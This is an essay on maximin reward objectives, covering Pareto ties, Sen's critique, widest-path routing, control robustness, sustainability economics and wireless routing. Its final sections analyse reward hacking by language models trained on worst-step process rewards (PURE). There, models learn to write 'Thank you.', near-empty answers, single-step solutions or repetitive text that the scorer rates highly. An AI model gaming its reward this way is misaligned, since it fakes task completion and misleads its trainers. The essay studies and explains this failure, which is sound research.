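The agent in that 100-step run gives up 240 points because its score depends only on its lowest reward. Even when it could collect higher rewards without giving anything up, it has no reason to. The reward streams 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5, 9, 9, 9 both have a minimum of 5, so the minimum objective ranks them equally, although the second is better at three steps and worse at none.

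This breaks the strong Pareto principle, which holds that an option is better if it is better in some part and worse in none. Maximizing the minimum still satisfies a weaker principle, that an option is better if it is better in every part, because raising every reward also raises the lowest one. So an agent would choose rewards of 6, 6, 6, 6 over 5, 5, 5, 5.

A sum also produces ties, such as the one between 5, 9 and 9, 5. But raising any reward raises the sum, so a stream never ties with an improved version of itself. Under the minimum, such ties are common. If rewards are whole numbers from 1 to 10, a four-step episode has 10,000 possible reward streams, and the minimum sorts them into only ten ranks. The 671 streams with a minimum of 5 all tie, though their totals range from 20 to 35.

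Rewards above the floor also disappear during training. The running-minimum conversion turns both reward sequences 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5, 9, 9, 9 into 5, 0, 0, 0, so the agent receives the same rewards from a mediocre policy as from an excellent one.

### Sen's objections

Economists made the same complaint about maximin in the 1970s, but they were comparing people rather than time steps. In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), Amartya Sen pointed out that the rule "can violate even the Pareto principle". Lexicographic maximin (leximin) does not, because when the worst-off are tied it compares the next worst-off, and so on.

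Sen (1974), in *Rawls versus Bentham*, had already described a related fault that appears even when total income is fixed. Suppose three people with the same needs have incomes of 5, 9 and 13, and each gains less from an extra unit the richer they are. If the richest gives 2 to the person in the middle, the incomes become 5, 11 and 11. The transfer reduces inequality and raises total welfare, but Sen proves that maximin ranks the two distributions equally, because the poorest person still has 5.

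Now suppose the incomes are 5, 6 and 100. The richest person gives 40 to the person with 6, and the poorest gives that person 0.1, which leaves 4.9, 46.1 and 60. Sen proposes that a good rule should approve at least some pairs of transfers like this, if the richest gives enough and the poorest gives little enough. Maximin never does, because it ignores the middle person's gain of 40.1 and counts only the poorest person's loss of 0.1. Leximin never does either, because it considers the other incomes only when the lowest income is the same in both outcomes.

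Sen also notes that maximin requires knowing only who is worse off than whom, while a sum requires knowing how one person's gain compares with another's loss. This favours maximin when nobody can measure such gains and losses. An agent's rewards, however, are already numbers on a single scale, so the sizes of the gains are available, and taking the minimum ignores them.

Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, traces how these criticisms developed. In 1977 Sen found it appealing to give priority to the worse-off person when two people's interests conflict, but much less so when one person's interests conflict with those of perhaps a billion others. Two years later he compared the worst-off rank to a dictator, though not a personal one, since different people can occupy that rank. Similarly, the step with the lowest reward determines an episode's score, however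 many other steps there are.

### How many routes tie for best

The widest path problem shows how large the set of ties can be. Suppose a network connects a start S to a destination T through four other points, and data can cross each link in either direction. The links have these widths:

| Link | Width |
|---|---|
| S–A | 9 |
| A–D | 8 |
| A–B | 7 |
| S–B | 6 |
| B–C | 6 |
| C–D | 5 |
| D–T | 5 |
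| S–D | 4 |
| C–T | 3 |

The threshold method deletes every link narrower than a candidate width. If a route from S to T remains, that width is achievable. At a width of 6, both links to T disappear, so no route can be that wide. At 5, only S–D and C–T disappear and T can still be reached, so the best achievable width is 5.

Every route that remains is then optimal. None of its links is narrower than 5, and no route anywhere in the network has a minimum above 5. Here are five of them:

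| Route | Link widths | Links | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–A–D–T | 9, 8, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| S–B–A–D–T | 6, 7, 8, 5 | 4 | 5 |
| S–B–C–D–T | 6, 6, 5, 5 | 4 | 5 |
| S–A–B–C–D–T | 9, 7, 6, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| S–A–B–S–A–D–T | 9, 7, 6, 9, 8, 5 | 6 | 5 |

The network has 11 routes that visit no point twice, and four of them tie for best. The last route in the table goes once around the loop from S through A and B before continuing. It could go around any number of times and still have a minimum of 5, so there are infinitely many optimal routes.

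Even without loops, the number of optimal routes grows quickly in larger networks. Suppose a driver starts at one corner of a street grid ten blocks by ten, and the only bridge to the destination is at the opposite corner. Every street is wider than the bridge, so the bridge sets the width of every route. The driver can reach the bridge by 184,756 different 20-block routes. All of them are optimal, and so are all the longer routes.

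An optimal route can also contain a suboptimal stretch. The route S–B–A–D–T has the best possible width, but it goes from S to A through B, where the narrowest link has width 6, even though the direct link has width 9. A shortest route cannot contain a suboptimal stretch, because replacing that stretch with a shorter one would shorten the whole route. In a network with two-way links, at least one optimal route is as wide as possible along every stretch. In this example that route is S–A–D–T, but an agent that maximizes only the minimum has no reason to prefer it.

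### What an indifferent agent may do

An agent with a perfectly accurate value function can still get lost in this network. Suppose only routes that reach T count. The value of every point on the way is then 5, because the agent can get to T from anywhere without using a link narrower than 5. At A, the Bellman equation gives

- min(8, 5) = 5 for going to D,
- min(7, 5) = 5 for going to B,
- min(9, 5) = 5 for going back to S.

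The values rule out only the two narrow links. An agent that picks any action with the highest value could shuttle between S and A forever. A time limit of 100 steps, with a low score for missing it, would make the agent arrive eventually. But the trip takes only three steps, so the agent could still wander for 97 steps first.

The objective also doesn't penalize waste, as long as the reward stays above the floor. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 2 on an unavoidable steep ramp. On level ground it gets 8 if it drives efficiently and 3 if it drives with the brake half on. The floor is 2 either way. The lower the unavoidable reward, the more the agent can waste without lowering the floor. A low reward that has already happened has the same effect.

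The objective gives the agent no reason to wander or waste energy and no reason to avoid it, so something else determines what the agent does. If a program takes the first of several equally good actions, its choice depends on the order in which a programmer happened to list them. A neural network rarely produces exactly equal estimates. It might estimate the values of two tied actions as 5.02 and 4.98, and the agent would then always take the one at 5.02 because of an estimation error.

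Two agents with the same objective could therefore reach the same floor but behave quite differently above it, only because their training started from different random numbers. In Tang and colleagues' small grid, though, every run reached the same solution.

### Masking in control

Engineers who score a system by its worst moment have run into the same indifference. Suppose a robot minimizes its highest future cost, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and is inside a hazard where the cost is 10. It could leave, with costs of 10, 0, 0, 0 and so on, or stay near the edge, with costs of 10, 9, 9, 9 and so on. The highest cost is 10 either way, so the robot has no reason to prefer leaving.

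Ganai and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. Outside the region where a system can stay safe, a controller that minimizes the highest cost may keep incurring smaller costs forever, so it isn't guaranteed to return to safety. Adding up the costs removes the tie, since the robot's total is 10 if it leaves and infinite if it stays. They describe a method that uses this total, and its controller returns to safety whenever possible.

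Another example comes from signal temporal logic, a language for stating timed requirements such as "stay in the starting area for five steps and visit the loading bay between steps 6 and 10". Engineers use it to score how well a system's behaviour meets a requirement. For "always", the score is the lowest margin at any time in the period. For "eventually", it is the highest margin, since one good moment is enough. Two requirements joined by "and" get the lower of their two scores. A positive score means the behaviour meets the requirement, and a negative score means it does not.

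Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, object that this score depends only on the most critical point. In one of their examples, a signal must stay above 0.5 at five points in time. A signal with a margin of 0.1 at every point scores 0.1, and so does a signal with a margin of about 0.5 at four points and 0.1 at the other. Their own score, which averages over all the points, is 0.1 for the first signal and 0.41 for the second.

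In another example, a robot's position must be above 5 and its battery level above 30%. At position 6, the margin for position is 1, so the robot scores 1 at any battery level from 31% to 100%. Mehdipour and colleagues use this example to argue for putting all quantities on a common scale, because one unit of position is not comparable to one percentage point of charge. A common scale helps only partly, since every battery level from 40% to 100% still gives the same score. Position runs from 0 to 10, so the robot's position margin is a tenth of the range, and the battery's margin is at least that large from 40% up.

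They also planned a longer task for a simulated robot. It had to stay in its starting area for five steps, visit one region between steps 6 and 10, visit another between steps 11 and 15, and avoid an obstacle throughout. Optimization software found two different paths with the same maximum score of 1. The robot reached the full margin in each region only once, at steps 10 and 15, the last steps allowed. The score doesn't distinguish between such paths partly because "eventually" counts only the best moment in the period.

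The margins that the score leaves out can affect how often a plan fails. In a simpler task with two regions to visit, Mehdipour and colleagues added random noise to the robot's controls after planning. A plan based on a smoothed version of the standard score failed 58% of the time, compared with 41% on average for a plan based on their averaged score.

Ahmad, Vasile and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic*, found the same problem in a related language. They say the standard score "masks" most of the signal. Their example task is to hold a signal at 4 or above for six time steps within a given period. Two successful signals both get a standard score of 0.099, but their averaged scores are 0.061 and 0.010. The signal with the higher average comes close to the limit at its fourth point, which dominates its standard score.

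Masking also affects failures. If that fourth point fell to 2, the signal's standard score would be −2, the same as that of another failing signal in the example. The averaged score would still separate them, at −0.35 and −0.61. An engineer therefore couldn't tell from the standard score which of the two failed attempts came closer to success.

### Surplus that a maximin plan leaves open

Ties do not always arise. In the linear economy described earlier, consuming 50 in every generation was the only maximin plan. If any generation consumed more than 50, society could shift some of the surplus to the poorest generation and raise the minimum. This is impossible in a network, because width cannot be moved from a wide link to a narrow one.

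Cairns and Martinet (2013), in *An Environmental-Economic Measure of Sustainable Development*, work out when different decisions can tie under maximin. A decision is consistent with a maximin plan if current well-being is at or above the society's maximin level and the decision does not lower that level for the future. In what they call the regular case, a decision passes this test only if it keeps well-being exactly at the maximin level and leaves that level unchanged.

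In other cases, society cannot use a surplus to raise the minimum. People may already have more capital than they need to sustain the maximin level, so saving more would not raise it. In the society with 144 units of capital, for example, the first generation could consume 100 and throw the other 40 away, and the plan would still count as maximin. Cairns and Martinet note that well-being or investment can go to waste in this way.

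The surplus can also lie in the future. Suppose the first generation cannot consume more than 50, but resources will grow so that every later generation can consume 80. The highest possible minimum is 50, so a plan that gives later generations 80 scores the same as one that gives them 50 or one that switches arbitrarily between the two. Maximin does not choose among these plans because nothing later generations give up can help the first.

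Cairns and Tian (2010), in *Sustained development of a society with a renewable resource*, study a society that lives off a resource with limited growth. Under some starting conditions, the society may have a continuous range of maximin plans that include a middle period in which the minimum does not constrain it. Cairns and Tian conclude that sustaining a minimum does not imply constant well-being. All the solutions they describe are Pareto optimal, so no generation could gain without another losing. These ties are easier to defend than a tie between using 40 units and throwing them away, because choosing between the plans means favouring one generation over another.

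How easily one resource replaces another can affect whether ties arise. Cairns, Del Campo and Martinet study an economy with two assets and find that this substitutability affects whether the maximin plan is regular. For example, if each fishing boat needs one crew, ten boats and six crews catch no more fish than six boats and six crews.

Economists have their own version of the threshold method. *Maximin, viability and sustainability* (Doyen and Martinet, 2012) uses an approach that describes every path on which an economy can sustain a chosen level of well-being. It shows that the same approach yields the maximin level, and that the maximin path is one of these paths. If the chosen level is below the maximum, more paths qualify, just as a lower threshold leaves more links in the network.

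### Leaving the rest to a second criterion

Defenders of the minimum can reply that ties are rare, or that they are harmless when something else decides between the tied options. Rawls considered a condition that would make ties rare. According to *Close-knitness* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015), he called the expectations of different income groups "close-knit" if they rise and fall together. If one group's prospects cannot improve without changing everyone else's, a society will seldom have to choose between 5, 5, 5 and 5, 9, 9. Some agents may be in a similar position, such as a robot whose smoother gait improves its reward at every step. But many tasks have separate parts, like a network in which widening one link does not improve the others.

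The other reply is that a tie for the worst-off person need not make two options equally good. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, discuss a weak principle that never ranks an option above another that is better for the worst-off person. When two options give that person the same amount, such as 2, 4, 9 and 2, 3, 3, the principle leaves them unranked, which is different from ranking them as equally just. This is compatible with the strong Pareto principle, because another rule can still rank 2, 4, 9 higher. Only someone who treats the minimum as the whole goal has to say that the two are equally good.

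Seen this way, a large set of ties gives the designer freedom. In the example network, deleting the two narrow links and then searching for the route with the fewest links gives S–A–D–T, which has no detours or loops. Similarly, the safety filters described earlier let an ordinary controller choose among the safe actions, and it would have little choice if few actions were safe.

This defence works when many options tie exactly, but otherwise the second criterion has no influence. A route with a width of 5.001 and 100 links still beats a route with a width of 5 and three links. An agent that learns its values from experience faces this problem even when the true widths are equal, because small errors in its estimates turn ties into apparent differences. In the earlier example of two actions valued at 5.02 and 4.98, the agent would never consult the second criterion.

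## How a past loss changes later choices

Ties between options also become more common after a low reward, because no later reward can raise the minimum. Suppose an agent's lowest reward so far is 2. Its score stays at 2 whether it then receives 3, 3, 3 or 9, 9, 9, or takes a coin toss between 2 and 1,000.

An agent that maximizes the sum of its rewards can ignore a past loss when it makes later choices, because the loss lowers the total of every option by the same amount. If the agent maximizes its lowest reward instead, the loss caps the score of every option. If the lowest reward so far is h and the lowest reward still to come is F, the episode scores min(h, F). When F is uncertain, the expected score is h minus the average amount by which F falls short of h. The shortfall is zero whenever F is above h, so the agent's choice depends only on how likely each option is to lead to rewards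 below h, and how far below.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot can take a busy aisle or cross a loading dock. In the aisle, its lowest reward is equally likely to be 9 or 3, where 3 is a near miss. On the dock, its lowest reward has a 95% chance of being 9 and a 5% chance of being 0, where 0 is a collision. The table gives each route's expected score for three values of the running minimum.

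| Running minimum | Aisle | Dock | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.5 | 7.6 | Dock |
| 3 (after a near miss) | 3 | 2.85 | Aisle |
| 0 (after a collision) | 0 | 0 | Tie |

After one near miss, the robot chooses a route with a 50% chance of another near miss over one with a 5% chance of a collision. After a collision, it has no reason to prefer either route, even though a second collision may do as much damage as the first.

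Whether this is a fault depends on the task. It is a fault in a robot that must avoid collisions, since a second near miss is a new danger, but not in network routing. If the first link of a route carries 2 megabits per second, a later link of 9 is worth no more than a later link of 3, because the data arrives at 2 either way. Engineers can also give up the spare capacity to reduce interference. In *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Routing and Spectrum Access in Physical Layer*, Cui and Yu (2021) lowered the transmission power of every link on a wireless route except the slowest, until all of them carried about the same rate. The total rate of three data flows rose from 4.88 to 5.29 megabits per second.

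Later rewards are also unlikely to fall below a low early one. If rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the tenth has a one in ten chance of being the lowest so far, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. In a 100-step episode, an average of about five steps set a new low, counting the first, and the other 95 or so don't affect the score.

### When the best action depends on the first reward

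Nägele and colleagues give a two-step example in which an agent has to remember its first reward to do well. At the first step, the agent has no choice and receives 1 or −1 with equal probability. At the second step, it can choose a safe action, which always gives 0, or a risky one, which gives 1 with 90% probability and −2 with 10% probability.

Suppose the first reward is 1. Playing safe lowers the minimum to 0. The gamble keeps it at 1 nine times out of ten and lowers it to −2 otherwise. The expected minimum from gambling is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, so the agent should gamble.

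Now suppose the first reward is −1. Playing safe leaves the minimum at −1. The gamble also leaves it at −1 nine times out of ten, since a reward of 1 can't raise the minimum, and lowers it to −2 otherwise. The gamble's expected minimum is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −1.1, so the agent should play safe.

| Policy | After 1 | After −1 | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
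| Always gamble | 0.7 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Gamble after 1, play safe after −1 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.15 |

An agent that doesn't know its first reward can only follow one of the first two policies or choose between them at random, which gives a result in between. The best it can do is −0.2.

The loss makes this agent more cautious, whereas the warehouse robot became more willing to risk a near miss. The cause is the same in both cases. Once the minimum is −1, the difference between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1 no longer matters to the agent, so it gives up an average reward of 0.7 to avoid a small chance of losing one more point.

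Nägele and colleagues report that the minimum update of Cui and Yu, which keeps no record of past rewards, scores −0.5 here. The missing record, which they blame, explains only a small part of the gap. The values they give for the two actions, 0 for playing safe and −0.2 for the gamble, match an update that counts the end of the episode as 0. Such an update ignores the gamble's reward of 1, because min(1, 0) = 0. Cui and Yu do not count the end as 0 in their own network calculation. With the end set to infinity, the gamble is worth 0.7 and playing safe is worth 0, so the agent always gambles and scores −0.2. The missing record therefore accounts for 0.05 of the gap, and the treatment of the end accounts for the other 0.3.

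Even the corrected update gives no sign of the remaining mistake. For the whole episode it predicts

0.5 × min(1, 0.7) + 0.5 × min(−1, 0.7) = −0.15,

which is exactly the score of the best policy, but the agent that follows it gets −0.2.

### Looking only ahead

An agent that uses the minimum update chooses the option with the highest F and ignores h, as if every step were the start of a new episode. In a task without chance, this does no harm, because raising F can never lower min(h, F). The option with the highest F is therefore always among the best overall, whatever has already happened.

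Considering only future rewards also breaks many of the ties that a past loss creates. Suppose an agent's lowest reward so far is 2. If it counts only the final score, it has no preference between future rewards of 3, 3, 3 and 9, 9, 9, because its minimum stays at 2 either way. An agent that considers only future rewards chooses 9, 9, 9.

The network from the previous section shows the benefit of looking only ahead if the data travels in the other direction, from T to S. The best first link, T–D, has a width of 5. From D, an agent that remembers this 5 could go to A, C or even back to T without lowering its score. An agent that looks only ahead compares the widths it can still achieve: 8 through A, 5 through C, 5 through T and 4 on the direct link to S. It goes to A and then straight to S. But when the data travels from S to T, the link of width 5 comes last, so looking only ahead doesn't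 help.

The guarantee no longer holds when outcomes are random. The agent then maximizes the average of F, and the option with the highest average F may not have the highest average of min(h, F). In the two-step example, after a first reward of −1, the gamble has an average F of 0.7 and the safe option has 0. An agent that considers only future rewards therefore gambles, which lowers its expected minimum from −1 to −1.1. It also departs from the plan that was best at the start, much as later generations do in the time-inconsistent savings plans that Calvo and others studied.

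The loss can be far larger than a tenth of a point. Suppose the gamble instead pays 1,000 with probability 99% and −1,000 with probability 1%. Its average is 980, so the agent takes it, although this lowers the expected minimum from −1 to about −11.

Considering only future rewards is a mistake by the stated objective, but a designer may still prefer an agent that does so. Such a warehouse robot would choose the dock, with an average of 8.55, over the aisle, with an average of 6, whether or not it had already had a near miss.

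The drawback of looking only ahead is that an earlier low reward would not give the agent more freedom later. The safety controller described earlier looks only ahead, so when it starts 2 metres from a corridor wall, it drives the robot to the centre line. If it also counted its starting position, the robot could work anywhere at least 2 metres from both walls.

### When earlier hops determine the reward

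A past loss can also interfere with training. In a 2021 paper, Cui and Yu trained an agent to build wireless routes one hop at a time. They write that the most intuitive reward would be 0 for every hop except the last, where it would equal the rate of the slowest link on the route. But if the slowest link is in an earlier hop, the reward is the same whatever the agent does next. They conclude that the agent could not make sense of such rewards during training.

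Suppose the first link of a route has a rate of 2, and the lowest rate on the rest of the route will be either 6 or 3, depending on the agent's next choice. The reward is 2 in both cases, so the agent doesn't learn which choice was better. It also can't tell why the reward was low, because it observes the distance, direction and interference of ten nearby nodes but not the links already on the route. The same choice in the same surroundings can therefore earn 2 in one episode and 6 in another.

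This makes learning harder but not always impossible. If the earlier links carry 2 in half of all episodes and 9 in the other half, the better choice earns 4 on average and the worse one earns 2.5. The agent could still learn which is better, but the difference is half its true size, and the variation in the earlier links adds noise. The difference disappears only if the earlier links are always at least as narrow as any later link.

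Long routes make the problem worse. The trained agent's routes had about 13 hops. If the narrowest link is equally likely to be at any hop, it comes before the last one 12 times out of 13.

Cui and Yu solved this by giving each hop a reward equal to the lowest link rate from that hop to the destination. For a route with link rates of 2, 7, 5 and 8, the two kinds of reward are as follows.

| Hop | Link rate | Whole-route reward | Onward reward |
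|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

With the onward reward, a poor first link no longer affects what the agent learns about later hops. The program calculates these rewards once a route is complete. It uses each link's signal quality in decibels instead of its rate, but both measures rank the links in the same order. For the last 20,000 of 290,000 training layouts, the agent stopped making random choices so that the rewards reflected the routes it would actually build.

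On 500 new layouts, the agent's three data flows carried a total of 4.90 megabits per second. The best of six simple rules, which always chose the neighbour most nearly in the direction of the destination, reached 2.92. After some tuning, a different rule that chose whichever of the four strongest neighbours was closest to the destination reached 4.56, so the agent carried only about 7% more.

These results show that an agent can learn good routes from the onward reward. They do not show how much the change of reward contributed, because Cui and Yu did not train a second agent with the whole-route reward. Their 2023 experiment does not answer this either, because it compared this method, which learned from finished routes, with the minimum update, which did better but also looks only ahead.

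In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-flow Routing in Heterogeneous Wireless Networks*, Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in networks where each node can use several radio technologies. They had already described it for a single flow in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Routing for Heterogeneous Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, where they concluded that an agent with the whole-route reward "is unable to learn during training". In both papers they say their approach is similar to Cui and Yu's, but the formula they print takes the minimum over the whole route, which would give every hop the same reward.

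This may be only loose notation. If the formula is accurate, their agents learned well despite the problem. In the single-flow paper, when there were enough frequency bands to avoid most interference, the agent averaged 9.01 megabits per second, compared with 10 for a central planner that searched the whole network for the widest path. With fewer bands, the agent did better than the planner, which ignores interference from hops it has not yet chosen. With two flows, the agent beat both the planner and the simple rules. Kim and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of reward in either paper, so nobody has measured the effect of the onward reward on its own in these routing tasks. A direct test would train the same agent twice, once with each reward.

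Like any method that looks only ahead, the onward reward also ignores past losses. This matters in a wireless network because a link's final rate depends partly on interference from hops that the agents have not chosen yet, so the outcome of each choice is uncertain. Suppose a route already has a link that carries 2, and the agent can continue with either a certain rate of 3 or equal chances of 9 and 1. An agent that maximizes the onward reward would take the gamble, which averages 5. But the whole route would then carry 1.5 on average instead of 2, because its slowest link limits it.

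With the running-minimum conversion, an agent that observed the narrowest rate so far and learned from the whole-route reward could make the right choice here. But it would again learn little from the later hops of any route that started badly, and many routes start badly early in training because most choices are random.

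## Language models trained on their worst reasoning step

A bad early step can spoil a chain of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, trains language models to raise the score of their worst step. This worked far better than training them to raise the total score of all steps, until the models began to score well by writing almost nothing.

The simplest way to reward a model for solving a mathematics problem is to check its final answer, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This requires someone to know the answer, and it doesn't show where a failed solution went wrong. A process reward model scores every step instead. It is usually a language model retrained to predict whether a step is correct, given the question and the steps before it. Cheng and colleagues trained theirs on PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people had judged each step. In their setup, a blank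 line marks the end of a step.

Engineers first used these scorers to rank solutions. A model writes many solutions to one problem, the scorer rates each step, and the solution with the best overall score is selected. Many engineers used a solution's lowest step score as its overall score. Training, however, normally adds up the rewards, and Cheng and colleagues argue that this summing is the main reason models learn to exploit the scorer.

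Adding up step rewards encourages padding, because every harmless step raises the total. If restating the question scores 0.9, ten restatements add 9 points, which outweighs a wrong step scored −0.7. A sum can also discourage a model from solving the problem at all. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a model has to rotate one complex number around another. Its first three steps plan the solution, and the other six carry it out with several mistakes. The table shows how much credit each step receives under a sum and under an exact minimum.

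| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

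Under the sum, a step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. Ignoring the baseline that training subtracts, steps with positive credit become more likely and those with negative credit become less likely. So the model learns to plan more and solve less, and even steps 4 and 6, which scored well, become less likely.

Under the minimum, the worst step and every step before it receive the worst step's score, and later steps receive nothing. The reasoning is that the earlier steps led to the worst one, while the later steps cannot change the minimum. The onward reward that Cui and Yu used for wireless routes would instead give steps 8 and 9 a credit of −0.32.

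### The weighting formula

Cheng and colleagues get close to this rule by changing the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone. If a solution has n steps with scores r1, ..., rn, the new reward for step i is

ri × exp(−ri/T) / [exp(−r1/T) + ... + exp(−rn/T)].

The fraction is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. T is a positive number called the temperature. A lower temperature puts more of the weight on the lowest score.

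Suppose three steps score 0.9, −0.5 and 0.8, and T is 0.1, the value used in the main experiments. Almost all the weight falls on the second step, so the new rewards are 0, −0.5 and 0. Adding up the rewards from each step onward gives credits of −0.5, −0.5 and 0, as the rule requires.

Steps with similar scores share the weight. Two steps with scores of 0.5 and 0.6 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and their new rewards add up to 0.53, slightly above the true minimum of 0.5. In the nine-step example, the first five steps get −0.66, steps 6 and 7 get −0.58, and the last two get about −0.01. In a comparison on one model, a temperature of 0.1 led to an average benchmark score of 45.6. A temperature of 0.01 approximates the minimum more closely but led to a score of 42.8, the same as a temperature of 1.

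### What the minimum achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained three open Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. At each training step, a model wrote eight solutions to each of 64 problems. Some runs used only process rewards, some used only checked answers, and some used process rewards plus checked answers on a tenth of the problems. The table gives the average accuracy of each model's best saved version on five mathematics benchmarks.

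| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Minimum alone | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Checked answers alone | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Minimum plus a tenth of answers checked | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Training on the minimum reward alone worked about as well as checking every answer. On one benchmark, MATH-500, runs with process rewards reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

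The result of 53.3 is less impressive than it looks because most of the lead comes from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems, where the combined method scored 82.5 and both alternatives scored 60. On the other four benchmarks, its average is less than one point higher than theirs. For the minimum alone, the five benchmark scores listed for Qwen2.5-Math-7B average 48.3, not the reported 49.3, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong.

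Training with the sum collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems had checked answers. By step 80 the model averaged about 30, well below its score before training. The team's published training records, *Logs of PURE*, show sharp changes in every measure at step 30. The runs with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

This comparison doesn't show that the minimum itself caused the difference in results. Under a sum, credit grows with the number of steps, so a long solution can cause much larger changes to the model. Cheng and colleagues list the minimum's limited range as an advantage, but an average over the steps would have the same range, and they did not test one.

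### Three ways to cheat

Models in these experiments learned to raise their scores without getting better at solving problems, which researchers call reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues describe three forms, each with a different cause.

Training on the sum of step rewards led models to think about problems without solving them. Asked to add three trigonometric expressions, one model wrote seven titled steps about which identities to use. The last step was to add up the results, but the model had not calculated any.

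In the second form, the model wrote its entire solution as one step. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the baseline, the typical reward that training subtracts to judge whether a solution was better than usual. They first subtracted the average reward per step once for every step in the solution. Suppose the other solutions to a problem have six steps and a total reward of 0.6, so the baseline is 0.1 per step. A solution that also earns 0.6 then scores 0.5 if it has one step, 0 if it has six and −0.6 if it has twelve. The model therefore learned to avoid the blank lines that separate steps. In the published example, it calculated the length of a line in a triangle in one long step and got √545 instead of 30. Cheng and colleagues replaced this baseline with one calculated per word fragment, which does not depend on how the model divides its solution into steps.

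The third form appeared when models were trained on the minimum reward and no answers were checked. From about training step 270, the process reward rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The models had begun to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. This happened in every run that relied on the scorer alone.

Checking answers did not prevent every collapse. In a run that doubled the process rewards and checked a tenth of the answers, Qwen2.5-7B began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five steps. Counting these solutions as wrong hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition test missed. The objective did not penalize this repetition, since repeating a correct step does not lower the minimum reward.

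### Why "Thank you." scored well

Cheng and colleagues attribute the near-empty answers to the scorer. Its only input is the question and the text so far, so its rating of "Thank you." cannot reflect the fact that nothing follows. They conclude that a model trained only on such a scorer will inevitably end up cheating.

This explains why an empty answer can get a good score, but not why a model would learn to give one instead of a real solution. Scoring by the minimum probably contributes, although Cheng and colleagues did not test this. Extra steps can lower an exact minimum but never raise it. Suppose an empty answer scores 0.65, the lowest step of a sound solution scores 0.9, and the lowest step of a flawed solution scores −0.7. The model then raises its expected score by attempting a solution only if it has at least an 84% chance of getting every step right. Under a sum, a sound solution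 with nine steps would score at least 8.1, far more than the empty answer.

The weighted version loosens this slightly, because adding a step that scores just above the lowest one raises the total a little. In the earlier example, adding a step scoring 0.6 to one scoring 0.5 raised the total from 0.5 to 0.53.

The strongest evidence about the cause comes from a later experiment in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026). It used Cheng and colleagues' code to train the same three models, with three runs for each combination of model and reward. The experiment compared two scorers built from the same language model and the same set of solutions. One learned from human judgments of each step, while the other used no human judgments and learned from the probabilities that a language model assigned to each step being correct.

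With the human-labelled scorer, all three models ended up producing near-empty answers, some of them only a line break, which scored about 0.65. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 steps. The runs without checked answers used twice Cheng and colleagues' learning rate, which may explain why they collapsed so early. But runs at the original learning rate with a tenth of the answers checked also collapsed, so the remedy that worked for Cheng and colleagues does not work with every scorer.

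With the unsupervised scorer, both mathematics models finished training with no sign of cheating, even without checked answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 54.3 on three benchmarks, compared with 52.6 when trained on checked answers alone. Neither scorer had access to what came after a step, so this limitation does not make near-empty answers inevitable, and the labels used to train the scorer also matter.

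Qwen2.5-7B did learn to cheat the unsupervised scorer after about 100 training steps, but in a different way. When asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote that there were two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and stopped. This response scored 0.99. Other published examples also stop after one correct opening step and score from 0.94 to 0.99.

These answers are the best evidence that rewarding the minimum step score encourages models to write fewer steps. The scorer accurately rated each step as correct, but a single correct step can have as high a minimum as a complete solution. Cheng and colleagues' explanation still accounts for part of the problem, since a scorer that detected the end of the answer could have given it a lower score for being incomplete.

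Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a third scorer on labels produced by the unsupervised one. With this scorer, Qwen2.5-7B wrote complete solutions in a single step. The team had kept Cheng and colleagues' settings, so the faulty baseline was probably not the cause. A likely cause is that a one-step solution has only one chance to receive a low score.

### Other objectives, similar cheats

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that models trained on the average of step scores, rather than the minimum, also wrote shorter answers with fewer steps, and attributes this to a length bias in the scorer. An average has the same weakness as a minimum, because one good step scores as well as ten equally good ones. Separating the scorer's effect from the objective's would require training the same model with the same scorer on a minimum, an average and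 a sum.

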